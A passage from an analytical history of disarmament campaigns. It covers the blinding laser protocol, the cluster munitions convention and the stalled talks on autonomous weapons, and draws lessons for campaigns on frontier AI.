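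Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May. According to Doswald-Beck, that report, the press coverage and further contacts with the ICRC prompted the Pentagon to review its policy. Senator Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums pressed the administration, and 51 members of Congress signed a letter in July. On 1 September the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations to ban their use. The Army had signed a $16.8 million contract for its rifle laser the day before. Doswald-Beck and Peters, a consultant to Human Rights Watch, both worked for organisations that wanted the ban, so they may give the campaign too much credit. But the Pentagon had defended these weapons for years, and it is hard to see why it would have changed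 its mind that summer without outside pressure.

In Vienna the chairman gave the protocol only four half-day sessions. On the evening of 3 October a few of the governments most concerned agreed on the disputed wording among themselves and presented it as the only text they could all accept. Nobody contested it at the next session.

### Why campaigners rejected "better blind than dead"

Laser weapons were unfamiliar, but everyone could imagine going blind, so the campaign emphasized the injury. The cover of the ICRC's brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, under the title *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* This grafted the issue onto an existing norm, since governments had already prohibited gas. It also gave the campaign pictures of victims before laser weapons had blinded many people, though they may have blinded a few. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned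 Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in the eye he was using.

American delegates repeatedly objected that a blinded soldier is better off than a dead one. This is a serious argument, because armies may lawfully shoot the same soldier dead. Campaigners replied that ordinary weapons leave most of their victims alive, whereas a laser would leave nearly everyone it hit severely disabled for life. Peters estimates that about a quarter of the people hit by weapons such as rifles die, and says that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. The ICRC also replied that armies would use lasers alongside guns. An attacker could not tell from a distance whether the beam had worked and would fire anyway, at someone who could no longer take cover,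 so just as many people would die and many more would be blinded.

The comparison of injuries is the better of these replies, because it rests on medical records. The other is a guess about how armies would combine lasers with guns, though a Pentagon consultant had described much the same idea for non-lethal weapons in the Gulf War. That guess is also hard to reconcile with the campaigners' claim that the lasers had little military value, since lasers that made killing easier would be useful to armies.

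The legal argument against blinding lasers came from the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which dates from the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Under this rule, an army may disable enemy soldiers but may not make their wounds worse than that requires. The landmine campaign relied mainly on the duty to spare civilians, but a laser can be aimed, so its opponents had to defend soldiers. Many officials found it hard to accept any limit on what happens to soldiers in combat. The US Army's lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy with a laser was lawful, since many ordinary wounds also outlast a war. India and Sweden thought it was already illegal. Governments that disagreed about the old law could still accept the protocol as a new rule.

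Campaigners also appealed to self-interest. ICRC experts expected blinding lasers to become as cheap as rifles and to reach rebels, criminals and terrorists. Rich countries would have them to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most before their own soldiers faced them. The US Marine Corps was already worried that enemy lasers would stop its men from using binoculars. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

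### What the protocol allows

The ICRC had proposed prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, but governments adopted a much narrower rule. Article 1 covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses, as their only combat function or as one of several. French delegates had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use, so the ICRC persuaded the conference to state that blinding could be one of several functions.

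Soldiers may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if the lasers accidentally blind someone. An earlier draft would have forbidden using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that their soldiers would face war crimes charges for accidental blinding. Germany answered that governments should worry more about the victims. The final text tells governments to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding, including training.

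Dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, are also lawful. The ICRC had argued that intentional dazzling was virtually impossible in war because a beam strong enough to dazzle in daylight would also blind. That was too sweeping, since armies went on to use dazzlers, but a laser that dazzles a driver far away can permanently injure someone much closer. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) warned that some new dazzlers could be blinding weapons in disguise.

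The exemption for lasers "used against optical equipment" is the most troubling. A laser aimed at a camera destroys the camera, but one aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them, because the lenses concentrate the beam. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call such blindness incidental, but the text leaves room for a government to make that claim. Ten governments also wanted to ban production, but the proposal failed after four objected that this would require inspections. The protocol has no system for checking compliance.

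Within three weeks, an Army lawyer claimed in a memorandum of 1 November 1995 that the conference had made it illegal to blind enemy soldiers en masse but not individually. Leahy and Evans protested, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the interpretation and said that his department did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

### Was the ban cheap for armies?

The common explanation for this success is that armies gave up very little. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, lists twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, the weapon does not work especially well, there are other ways to do the same job, the rule is clear and narrow, and armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon. Blinding lasers had most of these traits. Armies kept their targeting lasers, and dazzlers could often do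 the job of a blinding laser. Crootof calls the result morally bizarre, because a government may still build a laser to kill people.

The American record supports her. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the United States had spent an estimated $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. They worked only in a direct line of sight, and a soldier firing one could not easily tell whether he had hit anything. Perry found little enthusiasm among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Even Human Rights Watch, which later offered the ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare.

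But the Army did want its rifle laser, and planned to buy about 2,500 of them in a $275 million programme. This was a small sum for the Pentagon but a real commitment for the officers and the company involved. The Army's lawyers had concluded in 1994 that the device would remain legal under a ban, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical equipment. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's policy had been worded to protect the laser. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the text, the Pentagon cancelled the programme, which the protocol did not clearly require it to do.

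No government used its veto because armies gave up little by accepting the ban. That doesn't explain why the ban came in 1995, or at all, since armies can fund marginal weapons for decades when nobody makes them justify the expense. The campaign forced the Pentagon to justify the rifles before it had thousands of them, soldiers trained to use them and a factory that depended on the orders. Crootof is still right about the limits of the precedent, because this method worked on a weapon that generals hardly missed.

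### Whether the ban has held

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties. They include Russia, China and the United States, which joined only in 2009. All three stayed out of the landmine treaty. Norinco appears to have taken its laser off the market soon after the Vienna conference. Crootof found in 2015 that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in an armed conflict.

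Later incidents have mostly involved lasers that the protocol does not clearly cover. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers shone from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a laser. Both incidents happened outside war, and neither the US nor the Philippines reported permanent blindness.

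It is hard to say how much of this restraint the protocol caused. Human Rights Watch thinks that stigma may have discouraged even countries that never joined. But armies that saw little use for the weapon in 1995 might have left it alone without a treaty. Hardly anyone had used the lasers before the ban, so there is no earlier casualty count to compare with today's. The protocol also hasn't been tested as the landmine treaty was, because no government has yet announced that it needs blinding lasers.

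## How cluster munitions were banned

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Armies bought the weapon to hit targets spread over a wide area, such as columns of vehicles. It harms civilians during an attack because the bomblets explode across a whole field or neighbourhood. One type of French artillery shell spread 63 of them over as much as 18,000 square metres, about two and a half football pitches. It also harms civilians after an attack because some bomblets fail to explode, and farmers and children set them off months or years later, as they would a mine.

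Cluster munitions were harder to ban than blinding lasers, which governments had lost little by banning. The United States had dropped cluster munitions on Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, NATO armies had stockpiled them against a Soviet attack, and some European armies had recently bought new models. Even so, 107 governments adopted a treaty banning them in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Like the landmine campaign, the campaign against cluster munitions worked outside the CCW and without the great powers. Its main innovation was to make governments prove that the weapons they wanted to keep were acceptable.

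### A small coalition and a war in Lebanon

NGOs founded the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC) in November 2003, after American forces used cluster munitions in Afghanistan and American and British forces used them in Iraq. Several founders came from the landmine campaign but chose to set up a separate body. At first they called for armies to stop using, making and trading cluster munitions until the humanitarian problems were solved, not for a ban.

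The coalition never became a mass movement. It put its effort into the press and into lobbying particular ministers. In *Unacceptable Harm*, the fullest history of the campaign, Borrie (2009) writes that cluster munitions had less global appeal than landmines. He adds that many British NGOs had lost faith in mass protest after over a million people marched in London in February 2003 and failed to stop the invasion of Iraq a month later. Borrie is a former New Zealand diplomat who watched the talks from inside, and Norway, the ban's main sponsor, paid for his research.

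In 2006 Israel fought a 34-day war against Hezbollah in Lebanon. UN officials estimated that about 90% of Israel's cluster munition strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already in sight, and that up to a million bomblets lay unexploded in villages, orchards and fields. The war was the campaign's trigger event, but campaigners were already prepared. Belgium had passed a national ban, Norway's governing parties had promised international action in 2005, and Handicap International, an NGO that helps disabled people, was collecting data on victims worldwide.

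Handicap International's researchers confirmed 13,306 casualties from cluster munitions, almost 98% of them civilians, and conservatively estimated the true total at 55,000 or more. Their upper estimate of 100,000 was still far below the toll from mines. The campaign therefore argued largely that a ban would prevent future casualties, since armies still held huge stocks of cluster munitions, most of which had never been used.

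### Norway sets a deadline

In November 2006 the CCW's members met to review their treaty. A group of governments wanted to negotiate on cluster munitions, but because decisions required consensus, the members agreed only to hold more discussions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then invited governments to Oslo to begin separate talks, which became known as the Oslo process.

Norway had hoped about thirty governments would come to its February 2007 conference, and 49 did. Støre never used the word "ban" in his opening speech. The declaration committed governments to conclude a treaty by 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without specifying which ones did. Campaigners could therefore read it as covering all of them, while Britain, France and Germany could expect to keep their newer models. On the last morning nobody knew how many governments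 would sign up, but 46 did, and only Japan, Poland and Romania declined.

Governments could join the cluster munition talks on looser terms than the landmine talks, which had required them to endorse a comprehensive ban first. The vaguer wording brought in governments that owned cluster munitions, and the deadline kept the talks from going on indefinitely.

Participation then grew from 68 states in Lima in May 2007 to 138 in Vienna that December. Most of the newcomers were developing countries, some with bomblets in their own soil, and they cared more about the victims than about the weapon's military use. Survivors also spoke at the conferences, including Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer who had lost his hands and feet in 2000 to an American bomblet left over from NATO's air strikes. Some members of the coalition worried that they were exploiting survivors, so Handicap International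 gave the survivors medical and psychological support and a say in how they took part.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil stayed out of the Oslo process. But it made some of them more flexible in the CCW, where they could veto anything they disliked. In June 2007 the United States dropped its opposition to CCW negotiations, and in November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal". Borrie thinks some people saw the American move as an attempt to draw governments away from Oslo, but if it was, it failed. In 2011 the United States and other large holders backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments objected that it would give legal cover to the rest. The talks collapsed because the CCW's consensus rule, which had earlier blocked a ban, also let these governments block the weaker protocol.

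### Who has to prove what

Until 2007 most diplomats treated cluster munitions as a technical problem, to be solved by separating good models from bad ones. Germany proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would ban models with a failure rate above 1%. Under this approach campaigners would have to show, model by model, that a weapon was unacceptable, though armies and manufacturers held most of the data.

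Thomas Nash, the CMC's coordinator, and Richard Moyes of the British NGO Landmine Action wanted governments to define cluster munitions broadly, ban them all, and only then hear arguments for exceptions. Others in the coalition disagreed. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to call for a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" types, because they expected more governments to accept it. Nash and Moyes feared that any distinction between good and bad types would restart the arguments that had produced no result in the CCW.

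They lobbied the seven governments steering the process, and the draft that Austria circulated before the Vienna conference took their approach. It defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. The definition ended with the words "It does not mean the following" and three blank lines marked (a), (b) and (c). A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose an exclusion and persuade the others to accept it.

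About fifteen governments, mostly American allies, were alarmed. Britain, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands argued in Vienna that accurate and reliable cluster munitions should stay legal, and cited the ICRC, which had criticised "inaccurate" and "unreliable" weapons. The ICRC's delegates replied that these words described virtually every cluster munition ever used, and that nobody should treat them as a test for exceptions.

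Governments with stockpiles also complained that countries without any were deciding the matter. They had a point, since a country that owns no cluster munitions gives up nothing under a ban. But the owners knew how their weapons performed, so it was reasonable to ask them for the evidence.

### A 1% failure rate, checked in the field

The M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet, was the best candidate for an exception. It has a self-destruct device meant to blow it up if it does not explode on landing. Norway and Britain had regarded it as the gold standard, and its defenders claimed only about 1% failed.

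Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid doubted this. Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon, where her organisation was clearing unexploded bomblets, and the UN office in charge of clearance agreed to assign it sites where M85s had landed. Østern analysed the results with Colin King, an independent bomb disposal expert, and Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who could compare them with the Norwegian government's tests. They concluded that about 10% of the M85s had failed to explode.

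British forces fired some 2,100 artillery shells in Iraq in 2003, each carrying 49 M85 bomblets, or about 103,000 in total. The claimed failure rate of 1% implies that about 1,000 were left unexploded on the ground, while the 10% rate from Lebanon implies about 10,000.

The field figure is less precise than it looks, because the researchers had to infer how many bomblets the army fired, a number that testers on a range know. Østern also worked for an organisation that wanted a ban. But her co-authors included a government defence scientist, and even if they had overestimated the rate by a factor of two, the true rate would still be five times the claimed one.

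The calculation also shows that a percentage limit doesn't cap the number of unexploded bomblets, because that number depends on how many an army fires. Human Rights Watch estimated that Israel had fired as many as four million in Lebanon, and a 1% failure rate would have left 40,000 of those unexploded. Perfect reliability also wouldn't protect people in the target area during an attack.

Borrie thinks the study, presented in Vienna, had more immediate impact than any other in the Oslo process. AI campaigners who want developers to prove a model safe before releasing it are asking for the same reversal of the burden of proof. They can compare a company's test results with how its model behaves in use, but they will learn less from this about a catastrophe that has not happened.

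### How Britain changed sides

Britain was one of the largest users of cluster munitions among the states in the Oslo process. It had resisted negotiating a ban in the CCW, and it invented the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the types it was willing to give up, implying that the others were smart. In March 2007 it withdrew two older types but kept the M85 shell and a rocket for attack helicopters.

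Margarita Petrova's 2016 article *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* explains what followed by describing two kinds of pressure. In rhetorical entrapment, a government adopts humanitarian language, perhaps for tactical reasons, and its critics can then hold it to that language. Britain had accepted that it should give up cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm, and had defended the M85 as reliable. Once the evidence from Lebanon undermined that defence, ministers had to give up the weapon or look insincere. Enticement was the prospect of praise for leading the way, which a government could expect if it changed its mind.

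Campaigners had been collecting ministers' statements for this purpose. Article 36's *Out of Balance* (2011) examines what British ministers told Parliament about cluster munitions, and argues that a government claiming to balance military need against humanity must have evidence for the claim. The cabinet was also divided. The development secretary, Hilary Benn, wanted a ban, but the Ministry of Defence did not. Benn spent the last morning of the Oslo conference persuading his colleagues to endorse the declaration. During the Dublin conference, retired British commanders called for a ban in a letter to *The Times*. On 28 May 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, overruled his defence officials and announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. His decision deprived the other reluctant European governments of their most important ally, and the conference agreed on a text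 that day.

Entrapment explains the order of events well, since Britain gave up its weapons in stages as its arguments failed. It probably does not explain everything, because the army was already buying guided rockets with a single warhead, which made the M85 easier to give up in 2008 than it would have been in 2003. Entrapment, like naming and shaming, also depends on an earlier promise. The United States never joined the process, so campaigners had no such American promise to exploit.

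### What the Dublin text gave away

The treaty bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring cluster munitions. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years and clear their land within ten, though they can ask for more time. Britain and Germany wanted a transition period in which they could keep using banned weapons, but did not get one. The negotiating rules let governments settle disputes by voting, but they never needed to, as Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer who also works for Human Rights Watch, pointed out in Just Security (2023).

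Governments did fill in one of the blanks. A weapon with explosive submunitions escapes the ban if it meets five conditions: it contains fewer than ten submunitions, and each of them weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, can destroy itself electronically, and can switch itself off electronically. This exemption protected a German shell and a French-Swedish one, each of which releases two submunitions that search for a tank. The M85 fails nearly every condition. The conditions address both wide scatter and unexploded bomblets, whereas a limit on failure rates would have addressed only the unexploded bomblets.

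The more controversial concession, Article 21, allows members to take part in military operations with non-members that may use cluster munitions. Many governments in Dublin fought alongside the United States and feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted if American forces used the weapon in a joint operation. Under the article, members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or ask for them when the choice of munition is theirs alone, and they must try to discourage others from using them. Campaigners saw the article as a loophole, but several NATO members would probably not have signed without it.

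The treaty also forbids members to help anyone else do what it bans, and governments still disagree about what counts as help. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through companies from Turkey, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a treaty member.

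### What has changed since 2008

The treaty took effect in August 2010. It has 112 parties, which are bound by all of it, and 12 signatories, which have signed but not ratified it. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) includes both groups in its figure of 124 member countries.

The parties have kept the main promises. Researchers have confirmed no use, production or transfer by any party since it joined, according to Mines Action Canada's (2026) announcement of the campaign's annual report, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, which held 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Britain destroyed nearly 39 million of those bomblets by the end of 2013. Clearing contaminated land has been slower. Parties released 114 square kilometres in 2025, 15% more than the year before, but none finished clearing its land that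 year, and cuts in American aid have reduced the number of clearance teams.

Casualties from cluster munitions rose in 2025. In September of that year Human Rights Watch (2025) could still report that the annual number had fallen substantially since 2008, but a year later the Monitor counted at least 1,063 people killed or injured in 2025, 87% of them civilians. MAG (2026) puts the increase at nearly 240%, and B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026) calls the total the third highest since records began in 2010. The peak was 1,172 in 2022. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties in 2025, and leftover bomblets caused 117. Ukraine alone had 927, so the global total depends heavily on how many Ukrainian attacks investigators can trace to cluster munitions.

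Almost all of this harm comes from countries outside the treaty. Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar used cluster munitions in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026. Someone also used them in May 2026 in Mali, which is a party to the treaty, but the Monitor could not establish who.

### Stigma outside the treaty

Supporters say the ban restrains even governments that rejected it. Docherty argued in May 2023 that stigma had pushed some countries outside the treaty to stop using cluster munitions. Her main example was the United States, which had used them only once since 2003, in Yemen. She also noted that NATO countries had refused Ukraine's requests for them. Petrova thinks this treaty, like the landmine ban, restrained American policy.

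Two months after Docherty wrote, President Biden agreed to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. The United States had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024. Biden called the decision very difficult. Pentagon officials promised that no more than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode, and put the Russian rate at 30 to 40%. The argument that a low failure rate makes the weapon acceptable had already failed in Vienna. A typical American shell holds 72 bomblets, so even the promised rate would leave one or two unexploded per shell. Britain, Canada and Spain said they opposed using the weapon, but none of them penalised the United States.

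Biden's explanations are evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, since governments don't apologise for ordinary artillery shells. The norm made the decision embarrassing but did not prevent it. Earlier American restraint is weak evidence of stigma, as with landmines, because the United States was mostly fighting insurgents.

Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) also cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, both outside the treaty, when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. The protests suggest that governments expect the accusation to hurt an enemy, but they are little guide to whether the accuser will show restraint. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Researchers found new production in nine countries,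 including Poland and Romania, which had refused to endorse the Oslo declaration in 2007. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* dismissed the treaty as unverifiable, unenforceable moral suasion. The treaty has no inspectors, and its campaigners do most of the monitoring. Among members this has mattered less than the critics expected, because cluster munitions leave recognisable fragments that investigators can find. Among non-members, the evidence suggests at most that stigma has made the weapon more awkward to use and supply. This has not been enough to prevent either in a large war.

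Lithuania's departure suggests that the stigma can weaken among the treaty's members too. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to leave, citing the threat from Russia, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, months before the first departures from the landmine ban. Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munition ban, and by September 2026 no other member had followed. In Britain, Policy Exchange's *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* considers whether the country should remain in either treaty.

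## Why there is still no treaty on killer robots

Once somebody switches on an autonomous weapon, or killer robot, its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Campaigners have called for a ban since 2012, and governments have discussed these weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each got a treaty in about five years, but the campaign against killer robots still has none after thirteen. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed only to spend two more years working on a text that may not be binding.

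The killer robots campaign resembles the campaign on frontier AI more closely than the other weapons campaigns do. It began before the weapons had known victims, the strongest military powers want the technology, and the Future of Life Institute has been prominent in both campaigns.

### How the issue reached the United Nations

In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its members wrote papers and spoke at conferences, but they had little access to ministers. The cause gained little political attention until Human Rights Watch took it up in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the landmine campaign, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which started in April 2013. By May 2020 the campaign had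 160 member organisations in 66 countries.

Governments then moved quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council to call for moratoriums on making and using the weapons. That November France, which was chairing the CCW, got the other members to agree to talks, and the first meeting took place in May 2014. Blinding lasers had taken longer. Sweden and Switzerland sought a ban in 1986, but the CCW's members didn't negotiate one until their 1995 review conference.

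The talks were easy to start because they committed no government to anything, and any government that disliked their direction could block a decision later. After three years of informal meetings, the members set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. They told the group to discuss the subject and report on it, but have never told it to negotiate a treaty.

### Letters from scientists and a film

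The Future of Life Institute brought people who were building the technology into the campaign. In July 2015 it published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers, who described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They warned that because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials, an arms race would end with cheap copies on the black market. They also said that most AI researchers had no wish to build AI weapons, just as most chemists have no wish to build chemical weapons. Several thousand researchers signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies sent a similar letter to the UN, and in 2018 more than 160 companies and organisations pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

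The institute's best-known contribution was *Slaughterbots*, a short film it made with advice from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, and millions of people watched it online. In the film, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

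Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on its autonomous weapons policy, criticised the film in *IEEE Spectrum*. He thought it assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones, nobody would develop defences, and terrorists could obtain the drones and organise huge attacks with them. Russell, the institute's president Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied that the danger was scale, because one person could launch as many of these weapons as he could afford.

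It is hard to name a government that changed its position because of the letters or the film, and the CCW had decided to set up its expert group before the film came out. In the landmine campaign, retired generals told ministers that armies could do without the weapon. The scientists, by contrast, warned that autonomous weapons would be cheap and very effective, which also gives armies a reason to want them. Campaigners on frontier AI face the same difficulty when they warn how powerful the technology will become.

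### Why the landmine strategy fitted badly

In 2020 two German political scientists, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it had copied a strategy that did not suit killer robots. They were friendly critics, since both wanted binding rules and Sauer belonged to the committee that Sharkey had helped to found.

They argued first that the campaign was asking governments to ban autonomous weapons as a distinct kind of weapon, when autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any drone, missile or gun. The army can use it for some tasks and leave others to people, and a remotely piloted drone may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. Air-defence guns have fired at incoming missiles automatically for decades, and few governments would give them up. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until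 it detects a radar and then dives into it. The war in Ukraine has added harder cases, such as drones that a pilot steers until jamming cuts the radio link, after which software keeps them on the target the pilot chose. Campaigners stigmatise a weapon by drawing a clear line between what is forbidden and what is allowed, but here the same machine may fall on either side of the line depending on its settings.

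Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. Surgeons could recognise a mine wound, and everyone could imagine being blinded by a laser. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as a piloted one, so doctors cannot count its victims separately and campaigners have no distinctive photographs to show. Investigators may not be able to tell the difference either. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but it remains unclear whether anyone was steering them.

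The campaign's main legal argument, which came from the landmine campaign, was that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier and so must be indiscriminate. Rosert and Sauer thought this argument was risky to rely on, because engineers might make it untrue. If recognition software came to make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, the same argument would favour buying the weapons. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had long suggested that robots, which feel neither fear nor anger, might one day obey the laws of war better than people. Also, not every use of such a weapon breaks the law. One that attacks only tanks in an empty desert may endanger no civilians. These weapons do violate the principle that people should keep control over the use of force, but that principle was not yet a binding rule.

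The campaign's name also had mixed effects. "Killer robots" is short and alarming, and newspapers liked it, usually running it with a picture of the Terminator. But it made the subject sound like science fiction. Opponents could say that the weapons did not exist yet and talks were premature, much as governments had said about blinding lasers in the 1970s.

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. The campaign should rest its case on human dignity, arguing that a machine which kills a person on the basis of sensor data treats that person as an object, however accurate it is. Instead of a ban on a category of weapon, it should seek a legal duty to keep people in control of choosing and attacking targets, whatever weapon they use. And it should stay in the CCW but press for a majority vote, since they pointed out that consensus is a custom of Geneva diplomacy and not necessarily a requirement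 of the convention.

The argument from dignity is sturdier than the one it would replace, because better software cannot refute it. It also matches public opinion. In a late-2018 Ipsos survey of 26 countries, 61% of people opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of those opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. But it is not obvious that killing someone with a shell fired at a point on a map respects their dignity any more than killing them with an autonomous weapon. A defence minister who believes that machines would kill fewer civilians will ask why dignity should count for more than those lives.

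The duty of control is the best of the three proposals because a rule about what commanders must do does not depend on a list of machines. Negotiators would still have to agree on how much control is enough. The majority vote looks the least practical. Governments that lost the vote would not ratify the new protocol, so it would bind roughly the same countries as a treaty negotiated outside the CCW. Governments that value the CCW because the great powers belong to it would also be reluctant to force a vote.

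Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek made a related criticism in *When Stigmatization Does Not Work*, a 2022 article in *AI & Society*. They disputed the common belief that strong stigmatisation is always the best strategy for a disarmament campaign. They thought the campaign against killer robots had overdone securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat too grave for ordinary politics to deal with. They also thought the technology was too complex for the approach that had worked on mines.

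The campaign's harsh language probably made it harder to discuss which uses of autonomy might be acceptable. It is less clear that a milder campaign would have got a treaty. Russia has objected to negotiating at all, and a different name for the weapons would hardly have changed that. Some of the governments that now favour binding rules may never have heard of the subject without the name "killer robots".

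### From a ban to a duty of human control

The campaign was already changing its demand when Rosert and Sauer wrote. Article 36, the British NGO, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this standard, the person using the weapon must understand how it works and where it will operate, know enough about the target to make a judgement, and be able to step in before it is too late. The weapon must behave predictably, and someone must be accountable for the result. A soldier who approves every target a computer suggests, with a few seconds for each, would fail this test despite being formally "in the loop".

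In 2019 the campaign published the elements of a treaty that would impose a general duty to maintain human control. The treaty would ban weapons that could not meet this duty and set further rules for the rest. The ICRC reached a similar position in 2021. It proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, such as drones that hunt individuals. Others, such as air-defence guns on warships, would be allowed, with limits on the kinds of target, the area, the length of time and the number of attacks.

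In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026. According to the Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), they wanted bans and restrictions but did not call for a blanket ban.

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has kept both versions of its demand. On its website it describes its policy as new international law "to ensure human control over force", but in its petition it still asks the public to support a treaty banning killer robots. This is reasonable, since few people would sign a petition for context-dependent limits on duration and area, but it lets opponents respond to the slogan without addressing the policy.

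The campaign now also answers most of its critics' points. When critics call killer robots science fiction, it replies that armies are already using the technology. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said in November 2026 that autonomous technology, including AI that helps to pick targets, was being deployed on the battlefield. The campaign answers the point that machines will improve by objecting to "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data that a machine then acts on. This is close to the argument from dignity that Rosert and Sauer recommended.

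Because "meaningful human control" is vague, governments with quite different ideas about autonomy can all endorse it, and by 2020 a majority had said that people must keep control. That vagueness has been useful politically but is less useful in a legal text. American policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which would allow a commander to exercise judgement when deciding to launch the weapon and none afterwards.

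Governments also disagree about whether they need a new law. Opponents say commanders must already distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm, so a weapon that prevents this is already illegal. Supporters of a treaty reply that the people who wrote those rules assumed a human would make the decision. Existing law has no test for how long a machine may search without supervision, or how much its user must know. The supporters have the stronger argument, because even if every government agreed that the old rules apply, they could still disagree about what the rules require of a commander whose drone will choose its target an hour after launch.

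### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

The campaign has done well in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In November 2023, a month after the joint appeal, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Atlas of Wars reports that the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network, a member of the campaign, called this a major step forward. The committee passed further resolutions with 161 votes in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 on 29 October 2026. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 one.

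These large majorities backed modest texts. The 2025 resolution only encouraged governments to hold further exchanges, and Stop Killer Robots called its failure to start negotiations extremely disappointing. The sponsors had written the resolution to complement the CCW talks, so the decision on whether to negotiate a treaty still belonged to the CCW. Its five-yearly review conference was due to take place in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

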